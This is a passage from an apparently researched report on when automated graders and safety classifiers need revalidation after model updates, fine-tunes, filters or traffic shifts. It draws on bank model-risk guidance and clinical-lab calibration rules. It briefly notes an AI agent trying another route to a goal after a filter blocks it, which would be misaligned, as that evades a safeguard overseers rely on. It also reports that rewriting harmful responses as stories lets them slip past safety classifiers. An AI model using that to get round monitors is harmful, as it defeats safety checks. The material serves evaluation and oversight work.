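| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% |

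With all three training methods, every grader was less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points in maths and 0.1 to 1.8 on MMLU-Pro. Singh and colleagues attribute this to training on outdated answers, and retraining on newer ones raised accuracy in maths by 0.3 to 7.6 points. But graders that had not been fine-tuned also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points in maths, probably because a stronger model's wrong answers are harder to tell from its right ones. If so, these graders can also become less accurate as the systems they grade improve.

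These studies concern graders that check whether answers are correct, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders that check whether outputs are harmful. The outputs came from four models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, which received 100 harmful requests, some plain and some altered to get past the models' safeguards. People rated 6,642 outputs from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the graders were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Accuracy also depended on which model produced the outputs. For plain requests, a grader released with the HarmBench safety benchmark correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's.

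The low accuracy partly reflects the choice of outputs. To save labelling effort, the researchers had people rate only outputs that another grader had flagged, 78% of which turned out to be harmless. This left out the many plain refusals that any grader would get right, and the violations that grader had missed. The study therefore can't show how accurate these graders are in ordinary use, though it does show that a grader's accuracy on difficult cases can differ by 13 points between two models.

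When the model being graded changes, the best choice of grader may change less than the graders' error rates do. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with a different model writing the flawed answers. The graders' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same on four of the eight measures, with a correlation of at least 0.84 between the old and new rankings. A team might reasonably keep its preferred grader after a new release but still need to remeasure the grader's error rates.

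None of these experiments compares two successive releases of one commercial system. The effect of a minor update on the grader's accuracy therefore has to be inferred from the effects of larger changes, and it could be anywhere from negligible to serious.

### Fine-tunes and system prompts

The case for revalidating a grader after a fine-tune or a system prompt edit rests on inference. Both changes can alter the tone and format of a system's outputs, and graders are known to react to tone and format. Measurements of a grader's sensitivity before and after a real fine-tune or system prompt edit are missing.

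Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how style alone affects graders' verdicts. They took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so any change in the graders' verdicts came almost entirely from style. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each grader missed (1 minus its sensitivity).

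| Grader | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

When the responses were rewritten as stories with the same harmful content, the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.88 to 0.64. It missed 18 of the 50 harmful responses instead of 6, and WildGuard missed 6 instead of 1. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is so small. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more of the harmful responses, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones instead of 12%. Style commonly affects these graders, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the grader.

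Telling a model in its system prompt to act as a storyteller, or fine-tuning it on fiction, could plausibly have a similar effect on a grader. Either could also change which requests the system refuses, and therefore which violations remain.

Some graders are small classifiers that take as input a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers in which the model represents a text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) trained such a classifier on one version of a small Qwen model's embeddings, then shifted the embeddings gradually to imitate model updates. At the largest shift, the classifier's accuracy was 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Its average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a team that relied on confidence as a warning could easily have missed the failure. The shifts were artificial, so the experiment doesn't establish how much damage a real fine-tune would do, and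 it is weak evidence about language models that grade text. But it gives good reason to recheck an embedding-based classifier after any change to the model that produces its embeddings.

Fine-tuning poses an additional problem when the developer trains the system on violations that its own grader flagged. This training mostly removes violations the grader can recognise. The ones it misses never enter the training data, so they may become a larger share of the violations that remain.

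### Filters

A filter that blocks harmful outputs before they reach the user can have the same effect. No study described here measured a grader's sensitivity before and after a team added a filter, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists shifts caused by defences as untested. The claim about filters is therefore also an inference, but simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be.

Suppose the earlier grader, which catches 95% of blatant violations and half of subtle ones, is used on a system that produces 80 blatant and 20 subtle violations. The developer then adds a filter that blocks 90% of the blatant violations and 20% of the subtle ones, and the grader reads only the outputs that get through.

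| | Blatant | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations without the filter | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Caught by the grader | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Blocked by the new filter | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Violations that get through | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Caught by the grader | 7.6 | 8 | 15.6 |

Before the filter was added, the grader caught 86 of 100 violations, a sensitivity of 0.86. With the filter, it catches 15.6 of 24, a sensitivity of 0.65, although it treats each kind of violation exactly as before. The filter has made the system safer by reducing violations by 76%, but the number the grader catches has fallen by 82%, which makes the filter look better than it is. A developer who still assumed a sensitivity of 0.86 would estimate that about 18 violations remain instead of 24, which could make a false safety claim look true.

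The result depends on the filter mostly blocking the violations that the grader detects easily. If the filter blocked half of each kind, the mix wouldn't change and the grader's sensitivity would stay at 0.86. If it blocked a larger share of the subtle violations than of the others, sensitivity would rise.

Graders and live filters are likely to share some errors, because developers use similar models for both jobs. Eiras and colleagues note that safety judges are used both in offline testing and as live guardrails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also gives evidence that such models fail on the same outputs. When three of its four graders disagreed with the human label, the fourth's accuracy dropped sharply, in one case to 17%. If the graders' mistakes were unrelated, its accuracy would have stayed at its usual level, a little over 50%.

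In the extreme case, the filter and the grader use the same model and prompt, so the filter would block almost everything that the grader would flag. In the example, 14 violations would get through and the grader would catch practically none of them, so the system would appear to have no violations.

### New kinds of user input

The traffic a system receives can change even if the developer changes nothing. A company may open its chatbot to a new country or profession, or people may find new uses for it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) gives changing traffic as one of two common reasons why safety classifiers fail after deployment. The other is that the classifier learned a different policy from the one the deployer wants.

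The direct evidence that accuracy depends on the input comes from benchmarks and a competition, not from tracking a product's users. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, reports that a safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data resembling its training data and 0.448 on the competition's test data, which had a different distribution. The paper calls this the "validation illusion". Choosing the classifier with the best validation score had favoured features that stopped working when the data changed.

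A grader's accuracy also depends on the topic. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, accuracy varied widely among the 100 harmful requests. Keeping only the 41 on which the graders did best raised their average accuracy from less than 60% to 70%. Selecting requests by accuracy made some improvement inevitable, but the pattern was fairly consistent across models. If users move from topics that are easy to grade to ones that are hard, a grader's average accuracy will fall.

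A fine-tuned grader may also be more accurate on questions it saw in training. Singh and colleagues' best maths grader was right on 81% of new answers to questions from its training data, but only 71% of answers to unfamiliar questions. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored about 38% on both, so the unfamiliar questions weren't harder. Validating a fine-tuned grader on prompts from its training set can therefore overstate its accuracy on new users' requests. The 10-point gap here is larger than the largest loss Singh and colleagues found when moving to newer models.

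Changes in user input are easier to miss than the other changes because no release or edit comes with them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that if a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, there is no error signal until someone supplies true labels.

### Why rerunning the frozen labelled set isn't enough

Rerunning the frozen labelled set after every change is worthwhile because it can reveal that a provider has altered the grader's model or that someone has broken the parser. But the stored outputs come from the old version of the system being graded, so a good score doesn't make the old error rates safe to reuse. If Fiedler's imaginary team reran Mistral Large on Qwen 2.5's labelled biology answers, it would get a J of about 0.38 again, and it couldn't tell from that result that J is 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers.

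For a filter, a team can improve the test by running the filter over the stored outputs, discarding those it blocks and scoring the grader on the rest. In the example, this gives the correct sensitivity of 0.65 without any new labels. However, only 24 of the 100 stored violations remain, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.8. The method is also valid only if the filter has no effect on later behaviour. Users may rephrase a blocked request, and an AI agent may try another route to the same goal, leading to outputs that the frozen set doesn't contain.

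This shortcut doesn't work for a new model, a fine-tune or a new system prompt, because each changes the system's outputs. The team can send the stored prompts to the new system to compare the two versions on the same requests, but the old labels apply only to the old answers, so people have to label the new ones. If users have started to ask for different things, the stored prompts are also out of date, and the team has to sample from current traffic.

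### When old figures carry over

Old error rates remain valid if every violation has the same chance of being flagged and every acceptable output has the same chance of passing, whichever model wrote the output and whatever its topic, style or subtlety. Lee and colleagues' correction relies on this condition, under which the mix of violations does not affect sensitivity. The grader in the filter example fails the condition because it catches blatant violations more often than subtle ones.

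A program that checks whether an output contains a particular password nearly meets the condition, but a language model that judges whether an answer is harmful probably doesn't, given the results on style and on different models.

A weaker condition is sometimes enough. Estimates can be biased when a grader's accuracy is uneven across outputs, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which describes a version of its method that allows accuracy to differ between groups. The same idea works in the filter example if people confirm each flag and record whether the violation is blatant or subtle. Dividing each count by the grader's sensitivity to that type gives 7.6 ÷ 0.95 + 8 ÷ 0.50 = 8 + 16 = 24, the correct total. The team needs no new labels for outputs that the grader passed, but it has to assume that the two sensitivities are unchanged. That assumption may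 be wrong, because a filter that blocks 90% of blatant violations probably lets through the least blatant ones, and the grader may catch fewer than 95% of those.

A team can use labelled outputs from several systems to test whether the condition holds. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates whether a grader favours particular authors or longer answers, and demonstrates it on simulated data. The condition also matters for public comparisons. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades many AI systems with one ensemble of evaluators. Its designers try to minimise the "false-safe rate", the share of violations that the ensemble passes as acceptable. If this rate is higher for one system than for another, the first will look safer than it is.

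Fiedler accepts that a team can reuse error rates once it has shown they are stable for a particular grader and set of models. A newly released version isn't yet in that set, so someone has to label at least some of its outputs before the old error rates can apply.

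## What bank model risk rules say about monitoring and revalidation

Banks had to decide how long to rely on a model's validation well before anyone used language models as graders. They use statistical models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and those estimates affect whom they lend to and how much capital they hold. Banks fit these models to data on past borrowers, so the estimates can go wrong when the borrowers, the loan products or the economy change, even if the model stays the same. A grader's sensitivity can fall in a similar way when the graded system changes.

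In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this "model risk". OCC (2011) gives the example of a bank that changes its lending standards. If its credit model doesn't reflect the change in time, the bank can make costly decisions before anyone notices that the model has become less accurate. The guidance also advises banks to keep an inventory of their models that records how long they expect each one to remain valid. A grader's validation record could include a similar estimate.

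### The 2011 guidance and its yearly review

The 2011 guidance, often called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve letter number, applied for fifteen years. It set out several kinds of checks, each with its own timing.

| Activity | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing monitoring | From first use, as often as the model and its risk warrant | Checks on data and code, comparison with other models, analysis of cases where staff overruled the model |
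| Validation of material changes | Before the changed model goes into use | Tests suited to the change |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | A judgement on whether the model works as intended and the existing validation is sufficient |
| Full validation | "At some fixed interval", of unstated length | All the elements of validation again, with updated documents |

The OCC wrote that the yearly review "could simply affirm previous validation work" or could call for updates or further tests, so it did not have to be a revalidation. Full validation at a fixed interval was only "generally good practice". Some banks may have read the guidance as stricter than it was, because in 2025 the OCC clarified that it did not require community banks to validate their models annually. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) quotes this clarification.

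For a grader, the equivalent of the yearly review would be to compare the current grader, graded system and traffic with those in the validation record, and decide whether the old error rates still apply. This takes an afternoon and requires no new human labels, but it yields no new evidence about sensitivity, so a team that reports it as a revalidation overstates what it did.

In a full validation, validators examined the model's design and assumptions, reviewed monitoring results, and compared the model's estimates with what had actually happened. Regulators call this comparison outcomes analysis, and it is the part that corresponds to checking a grader against human reference labels. Loans can take years to default, so the OCC also recommended "early warning" measures that start soon after a model's introduction, but it did not accept them as a substitute for the later comparison with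 real outcomes.

When a bank adjusted a model, the guidance recommended testing the original and adjusted versions against the same outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, the bank was to expect more work before switching. An old and a new grader can be compared in the same way, by running both on a frozen labelled set.

The OCC wanted validators to have no stake in whether a model passed. It observed that the people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that favours them, and may believe the model is sound because its results look good for the bank. An AI product team likewise has little reason to question a grader that misses violations, because the misses make its product look safer.

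### The guidance that replaced it

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text with a shorter one. The Federal Reserve published it as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

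The guidance no longer sets a yearly minimum. The timing and frequency of validation now depend on the model's purpose and method, how often and how extensively it changes, the limits of the data, and "other practical constraints". Two banks can therefore validate the same model on different schedules and both follow the guidance.

How much checking a model needs depends on its materiality, which the Federal Reserve defines as a combination of exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and a model that helps a bank meet a legal requirement generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do no more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make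 it material later.

For a grader, exposure might be the number of outputs or releases that depend on its verdicts, and purpose would separate a grader that supports a safety case from one that sorts bug reports. The distinction is useful because the safety-case grader can deserve strict checking even if it reads only a few hundred outputs.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but the 2026 guidance allows exceptions, such as an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on it, and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The 2011 version also allowed early use, for example when data were scarce, but was stricter about completing the validation. Control staff could grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, subject to constraints such as a timeline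 for finishing the work, while the 2026 guidance mentions no timeline.

A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data. The Federal Reserve says the same principles still apply, so the bank should keep monitoring whether the model is accurate and fit for its purpose. The 2011 guidance was more specific, telling banks to validate their own use of the product, monitor it using their own outcomes, and plan for the vendor withdrawing it. Most teams that grade with a commercial language model are in the same position as these banks. A provider's benchmark scores don't show how well the model applies a particular team's rubric, and Ayyagari and Sunkavalli each lost access to a grader mid-study.

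The guidance is not binding. The agencies state that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act if poor model risk management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices.

### Generative AI falls outside it

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered. The guidance would probably apply to a small trained classifier that a bank used to detect forbidden outputs, but it would not apply to a language model doing the same job. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many questions about AI themselves.

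In April the agencies promised to publish "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI. The request was still at the planning stage on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI, following an executive order. OCC (2026) says the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. It suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure, how much authority the system has, and how closely people oversee it. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

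The framework's part on validation fits automated graders well. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the frequency of checks may depend on how fast the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and whether it relies on outside models that are continuously updated. A bank may also reassess each use when a material change occurs, and monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance. But the framework gives no intervals or thresholds and creates no new requirements.

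### Numerical thresholds in the European Union

EU law is much more specific about the credit risk models used to set a bank's capital requirement. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own models to calculate its risk-weighted exposure, which is roughly the amount it has lent, adjusted for risk. A lower figure lets the bank hold less capital, so supervisors want to know about model changes that reduce the figure.

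The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) governs changes to banks' models. The most important changes need the supervisor's permission. The bank must give at least two months' notice of some others and report the rest afterwards. The regulation sorts changes mainly using long lists, with numerical thresholds as a backstop.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical rules for banks, now wants to rely more on quantitative thresholds to classify model changes. In its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026), a change is material if it reduces the bank's total risk-weighted exposure for credit by at least 1.5%, or the part that the model covers by at least 15%. A reduction of at least 5% in that part requires advance notice. The EBA sent this draft to the European Commission on 30 March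 2026, and the 2014 version applies until the Commission adopts the new one.

Suppose a bank has a total risk-weighted exposure of €200 billion, and none of the changes below is on one of the lists.

| Exposure under the model, before and after | Fall for the model | Fall for the bank | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion to €9.8 billion | 2% | 0.1% | Report afterwards |
| €10 billion to €9.3 billion | 7% | 0.35% | Give two months' notice |
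| €10 billion to €8.4 billion | 16% | 0.8% | Get permission |
| €100 billion to €96.5 billion | 3.5% | 1.75% | Get permission |

The bank must calculate the effect on the same loans at the same date, so that a change in its lending doesn't distort the comparison. It also may not split a material change into smaller ones to stay under a threshold, although it can phase in a change that takes more than a year if it notifies the supervisor of the plan. The stricter category applies "in case of doubt".

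Some changes need permission whatever their size, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, or training the model to predict outside credit ratings instead of the bank's own record of defaults. The EBA reasons that these changes alter how people must interpret the model, even if the total hardly moves.

The draft has a separate rule for using an existing model on new kinds of loans. The bank needs permission unless it can show that the model is representative of the new loans, and even then it needs permission if they add 15% or more to the exposure the model covered before. The EBA explains that the test for changes to the model doesn't address the risk that it performs badly on unfamiliar loans. Graders also need a separate check when they are used on a new system, because rerunning them on stored outputs can't show how they perform on that system.

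In the US guidance, "materiality" describes the importance of the model, while in the EU rules it describes the importance of a change or a new use. A team that maintains graders needs both ideas, because a small edit to a grader that supports a safety case may deserve more attention than a complete replacement of one that nobody relies on.

The US guidance became less demanding in 2026, and the EU rules will too if the Commission adopts the EBA's draft. The EBA says the number of material changes had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to models, so its draft shortens the list of changes that always need permission. Strict triggers can discourage improvements to graders too. If every reworded prompt required a fresh labelled sample, a team might keep a worse prompt to avoid the work, or stop reporting its edits.

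### What carries over to graders

The biggest difference between a credit model and a grader is that a bank discovers a credit model's mistakes in the normal course of business. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 loans will default within a year and 300 do, the bank learns from the payments it collects that the model was too optimistic. If a grader passes 35 of 100 violations, they stay among the outputs marked acceptable until a person reads them. Complaints and incident reports may expose a few, probably the most conspicuous, but they can't be used to calculate the grader's sensitivity.

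Banks see what happens to the loans they approve, but never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. A team that checks only flagged outputs has the opposite gap, since it discovers its false alarms but learns nothing about the outputs that passed. Banks get the data for outcomes analysis largely as a by-product of their business, while a grader's owner has to pay for human labels. Regulators could leave the timing flexible partly because loan losses will eventually reveal a bad model, a safeguard that a team lacks if it postpones labelling its outputs.

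Two of the easier checks in the OCC's 2011 guidance are much less useful for automated graders because both can miss a grader's errors. The OCC treated frequent overrides by staff as a sign that a model needed revision. Reviewers who often overturn a grader's flags provide the same signal, but only about its specificity. The guidance also recommended comparing a model with an alternative, but warned that agreement between them could give false comfort. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders tend to fail on the same outputs, which makes that danger greater.

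The EU's percentages don't transfer to graders either. They measure how much a model's output changes, which matters to a supervisor because the output determines the bank's capital, but they don't measure whether the model has become less accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stored outputs are violations, and a grader flags 116 outputs, of which 86 are violations and 30 are acceptable. Its replacement also flags 116, but 66 are violations and 50 are acceptable. Sensitivity has fallen from 0.86 to 0.66, but the change wouldn't cross any threshold of this kind because the flagged rate is the same. A materiality test for graders therefore has to use error rates.

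The design of the EU rules is more useful for AI developers than their numerical thresholds. The thresholds for model changes count only reductions in risk-weighted exposure, since an increase makes the bank hold more capital. Similarly, under the draft, a bank must give advance notice before it removes a validation test without replacing it or lowers the standard for passing one, but need only report afterwards if it makes validation stricter. An AI developer could demand more evidence for a grader change that lowers the flagged rate than for one that raises it, though a rise in false alarms can also distort a reported violation rate. The ban on splitting changes can be applied directly to graders. Ten small prompt edits can add up to a large change, so a team should compare the latest version with the last validated one as well as with the previous one.

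Many teams also use one grader for several evaluations. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider the combined risk when several models share data, assumptions or methods. The EBA requires a separate assessment for each rating system that a single change affects. A new version of a shared grader could be harmless in an evaluation of medical answers but damaging in one of copyright, so teams shouldn't rely on a good result in the first to approve the grader for the second.

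A developer may also have to use a grader before validating it on a new model, because it needs safety results before people have labelled enough of the model's outputs. Following the banks' approach, the developer could report the results as provisional, have people read more of the outputs, and make no safety claim that depends on the grader's previously measured sensitivity. The outputs people read have to include some that the grader passed. A deadline for the missing validation, as in the 2011 guidance, would keep the exception from becoming permanent.

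Bank practice is least helpful on frequency. A developer that updates its AI system every month will release twelve versions between yearly reviews. The 2026 guidance is better in principle because it ties timing to the pace of change, but the bank still chooses the schedule, so an outside auditor can't use the guidance to tell a developer that a grader's validation has lapsed. Clinical laboratories, by contrast, work with fixed dates and named events.

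## How clinical laboratories decide when to re-check an assay

An assay is a laboratory test that measures or detects a substance in a sample. A common one measures creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. An analyser mixes the patient's serum with reagents, chemicals that react with the creatinine, and converts the strength of the reaction into a concentration. Manufacturers make reagents in batches called lots, and two lots of the same reagent can give different readings for the same patient.

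To keep readings accurate, laboratories use materials with known contents. Calibrators set the conversion from the measured reaction to a concentration. Controls stand in for patient samples, and staff measure them regularly to check whether the assay still gives the expected result.

Calibration adjusts an instrument until its readings match the calibrators. To verify the calibration, the laboratory measures samples of known concentration in the same way as patient samples and checks, without adjusting the instrument, that the readings are close enough to the known values. If they aren't, the laboratory has to recalibrate, according to *Calibration and Calibration Verification*, a brochure from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which oversees US clinical laboratories. Revalidating a grader likewise means checking it without adjusting it.

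### Every six months, and after certain events

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 set federal standards for US laboratories that test human samples. The deadline for calibration verification is in section 493.1255 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, whose text appears with its companion rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*. A laboratory has to verify an assay's calibration at least once every six months and whenever one of these events occurs:

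| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| Complete change of reagents | Exempt if the laboratory can show that the change has no effect on the reportable range and no adverse effect on control values |
| Major preventive maintenance, or replacement of critical parts | The work may influence the assay's performance |
| Controls show an unusual trend or shift, or fall outside their limits | Other ways of finding and correcting the problem have failed |
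| The laboratory's own schedule calls for an earlier check | None |

The reportable range is the span of results the laboratory can report to doctors. Verification has to cover at least a minimal or zero value, one in the middle and one near the top, because an assay can be accurate in the middle of its range and wrong at either end.

Routine control measurements don't normally count as verification. CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), the guidance for inspectors, makes an exception for automated chemistry analysers if the laboratory tests low, middle and high controls more than once each testing day, gets acceptable results and uses controls traceable to national reference materials. Calibrating at low, middle and high levels at least every six months also meets the verification requirement. Instruments calibrated at the factory and tests that CMS considers non-quantitative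 need no verification.

The same six-month limit covers most other assays, so it can't reflect how quickly each one drifts. Its advantage over the US banking guidance is that an outsider can enforce it. CMS tells inspectors to read the maintenance records and check that the laboratory verified calibration after major work, so they don't have to argue about whether the laboratory's schedule was reasonable.

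### The exemption by demonstration

After a complete change of reagents, a laboratory can skip verification only if it can demonstrate that the new lot numbers do not affect the range used to report patient results and do not adversely affect the control values. CMS has inspectors ask laboratories that skipped verification what data they hold to document both points, and a laboratory without such data does not qualify for the exemption, even if the new lot was good.

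The exemption applies only to reagents, and the rule has no similar exemption for replaced parts or unexplained shifts in the controls. It also removes only one duty, so the laboratory must still test controls with the new reagents before it resumes patient testing, and must still meet the six-month deadline.

If 12 packs of reagents have the same lot number and arrive in the same shipment, CMS lets a laboratory verify calibration with one pack for all 12. This doesn't cover a later shipment of the same lot, which makes sense because heat or delay in transit can damage reagents.

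### Controls, comparisons and the look-back rule

By default, section 493.1256 requires laboratories to run two controls of different concentrations on each day of patient testing for a quantitative assay, or one positive and one negative control for a yes-or-no assay. Staff must treat controls exactly like patient samples, and the laboratory can't report patient results until the controls pass. If it uses calibration material as a control, that material must come from a different lot than the one used to set the calibration or cut-off. Otherwise the laboratory would be testing the assay on the material used to adjust it, which is the problem that held-out labels solve for graders.

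Many laboratories can replace the default schedule with their own plan, based on an assessment of what could go wrong. They need data from their own premises to justify the plan, because CMS doesn't accept the manufacturer's data alone. The director also has to consider revising the plan when the specimens, test system, reagents, environment or staff change.

If a laboratory runs the same test with different methods, on different instruments or at different sites, Section 493.1281 requires it to evaluate twice a year how the results relate. One way is to split a patient's sample and measure each part on a different instrument. CMS expects the laboratory to set written limits for acceptable differences and to take corrective action when results exceed them. The comparison can show that two instruments disagree, but not which is right unless the sample has a known value.

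The same section requires a system for spotting patient results that look inconsistent with other information, such as the patient's age, diagnosis or other test results. CMS gives the example of checking whether three times a patient's haemoglobin matches the haematocrit, a related measure of red blood cells. Checks like this need no reference material, so a laboratory can run them on every patient.

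When a control or calibration check fails, section 493.1282 requires the laboratory to evaluate all patient results from the failed run, and all those since the last acceptable run, to determine whether the problem affected them. The laboratory must also find and correct the cause before it resumes testing.

The look-back rule gives laboratories a practical reason to check often. If an assay produces 700 results a day, a failed control puts about 700 results in doubt when the laboratory runs controls every morning, and about 21,000 when it runs them monthly.

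Problems found outside the laboratory can affect results from much more than one day earlier. In Hong Kong, according to The Standard's *HA follows up on defective PSA reagent recall*, Abbott Laboratories reported on 27 May that two lots of its reagents for prostate-specific antigen, a marker for prostate cancer, could give falsely high readings. One hospital had run 406 tests with them since 28 April, and it urgently recalled 70 high-risk patients. Without a record of which lot produced each result, the hospital couldn't have limited its review to those 406 tests.

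### Why controls can miss a bad lot

*Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at a hospital in Nanjing. On 16 November 2017, laboratory staff noticed that several patients' creatinine results didn't fit their symptoms or earlier results, although the controls were normal. A technician had started a new reagent lot without the usual comparison against the old one.

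The laboratory then measured samples from 20 patients with both lots. The patients' results were 34% higher on average with the new lot, while the two controls were 0.3% and 1.0% lower. The concentration in the controls doesn't explain this difference. One control contained about 135 micromoles per litre, and two of the patients had almost the same level with the old lot, but their results were 80% and 6% higher with the new one.

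Controls can miss such errors because they aren't ordinary patient samples. Manufacturers process them, and their matrix (everything in the material except the substance being measured) can react differently with a new reagent. A material is "commutable" if it behaves like patient samples across the methods being compared. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies*, a paper on blood tests for cancer DNA, warns that non-commutable materials can lead to over-optimistic claims about a test's performance.

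The Nanjing case was extreme, but disagreement between controls and patient samples is common. *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots* (2010) examined 1,483 comparisons from 661 reagent lot changes. In 40.9% of them, the change in the control results differed significantly from the change in the patient results, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Even where the controls had moved by less than one standard deviation, 37.7% differed significantly. Many of these differences may have been too small to matter to a patient, but the study concluded that controls can't verify whether patient results are consistent between lots.

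This exposes a weakness in the American exemption. The Nanjing lot would have satisfied the condition about control values, and the exemption doesn't explicitly require a laboratory to test patient samples with both lots. The trigger also applies only to a complete change of reagents. The creatinine assay used two reagents, and when Chen and colleagues replaced only the faulty one, the readings rose just as much. A separate US rule reduces that risk by forbidding laboratories from mixing components from different lots of a kit unless the manufacturer allows it.

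The patients' results did reveal the problem. The daily median creatinine level had stayed between 61 and 70 over the previous month, but on the day of the change it was 102. The laboratory retested all 360 patients' samples with the old reagents before issuing any reports.

### Comparing two lots on patient samples

Laboratories usually check a new reagent lot by measuring the same patient samples with the old and new lots. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which publishes guidelines for laboratories, has a standard method for this called EP26. The current edition, *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change* (Johansen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022), divides the work into a setup that a laboratory does once for each assay and a short test that it repeats for every new lot.

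During setup, the laboratory chooses a critical difference, the smallest shift between lots that would matter for patients. It also needs to know how much repeated measurements vary within one lot. The ratio of these two figures largely determines how many samples the test requires.

To check a new lot, the laboratory measures patient samples with both the old and new lots and averages the differences. It rejects the new lot if the average exceeds 60% of the critical difference, which is the smallest shift that would matter. Suppose measurements within one lot have a standard deviation of 2 units. If the critical difference is 6 units, or 3 standard deviations, the limit is 3.6 units, and three samples give about a 93% chance of rejecting a lot that is 6 units off. If the critical difference is 3 units, or 1.5 standard deviations, the limit is 1.8 units, and the laboratory needs ten samples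 for a 91% chance of rejecting a lot that is 3 units off. The limit is lower than the critical difference because random variation can make a bad lot look better than it is.

These numbers assume that the variation is independent from one sample to the next. Adding samples to a run doesn't average out an error that affects them all equally. If a small part of the variation is of this kind, so that the standard deviation within a run is 95% of the total, the second example needs 114 samples instead of ten.

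CLSI's *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change Implementation Guide* has the laboratory investigate a lot that exceeds the limit in the test. Patient results take precedence over controls, so if the patient results agree but the controls have moved, the laboratory accepts the lot and updates the controls' target values.

The method's usefulness depends on how the critical difference is set. *Research and discussion on the evaluation scheme of reagent lot‐to‐lot differences* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the first edition of EP26 to 16 assays for hormones, vitamins and tumour markers. The assays needed between 3 and 12 samples each, whereas the laboratory had previously used five for every assay. But the researchers calculated the critical difference from each assay's own variability, not from what doctors needed, so less precise assays were allowed larger shifts.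 For low levels of progesterone, the new limit was more than twice the old one.

Tao and colleagues also found that only 62 of the laboratory's 245 earlier measurements had used samples near a level at which doctors make decisions. The rest gave little indication of whether a new lot would change a patient's diagnosis. Neither the old nor the new method rejected a lot in any of the 32 comparisons, so the study can't show which is better at catching a bad lot.

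Comparing each lot only with the previous one can also miss a gradual drift. In the first example above, three successive lots could each read 3 units higher than the last and still pass. Together they would raise results by 9 units, which exceeds the critical difference of 6. Johansen and colleagues list monitoring long-term trends among the method's limitations.

### Graders in laboratory terms

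Most of the laboratory's vocabulary has a counterpart in grading.

| Laboratory | Grader |
|---|---|
| Reagent lot | Version of the grader's model |
| Calibrator | Labelled outputs used to tune the prompt or cut-off |
| Control material | Frozen labelled set |
| Patient sample | Fresh output from the graded system |
| Reportable range | Violations from blatant to subtle |
| Calibration verification | Revalidation |

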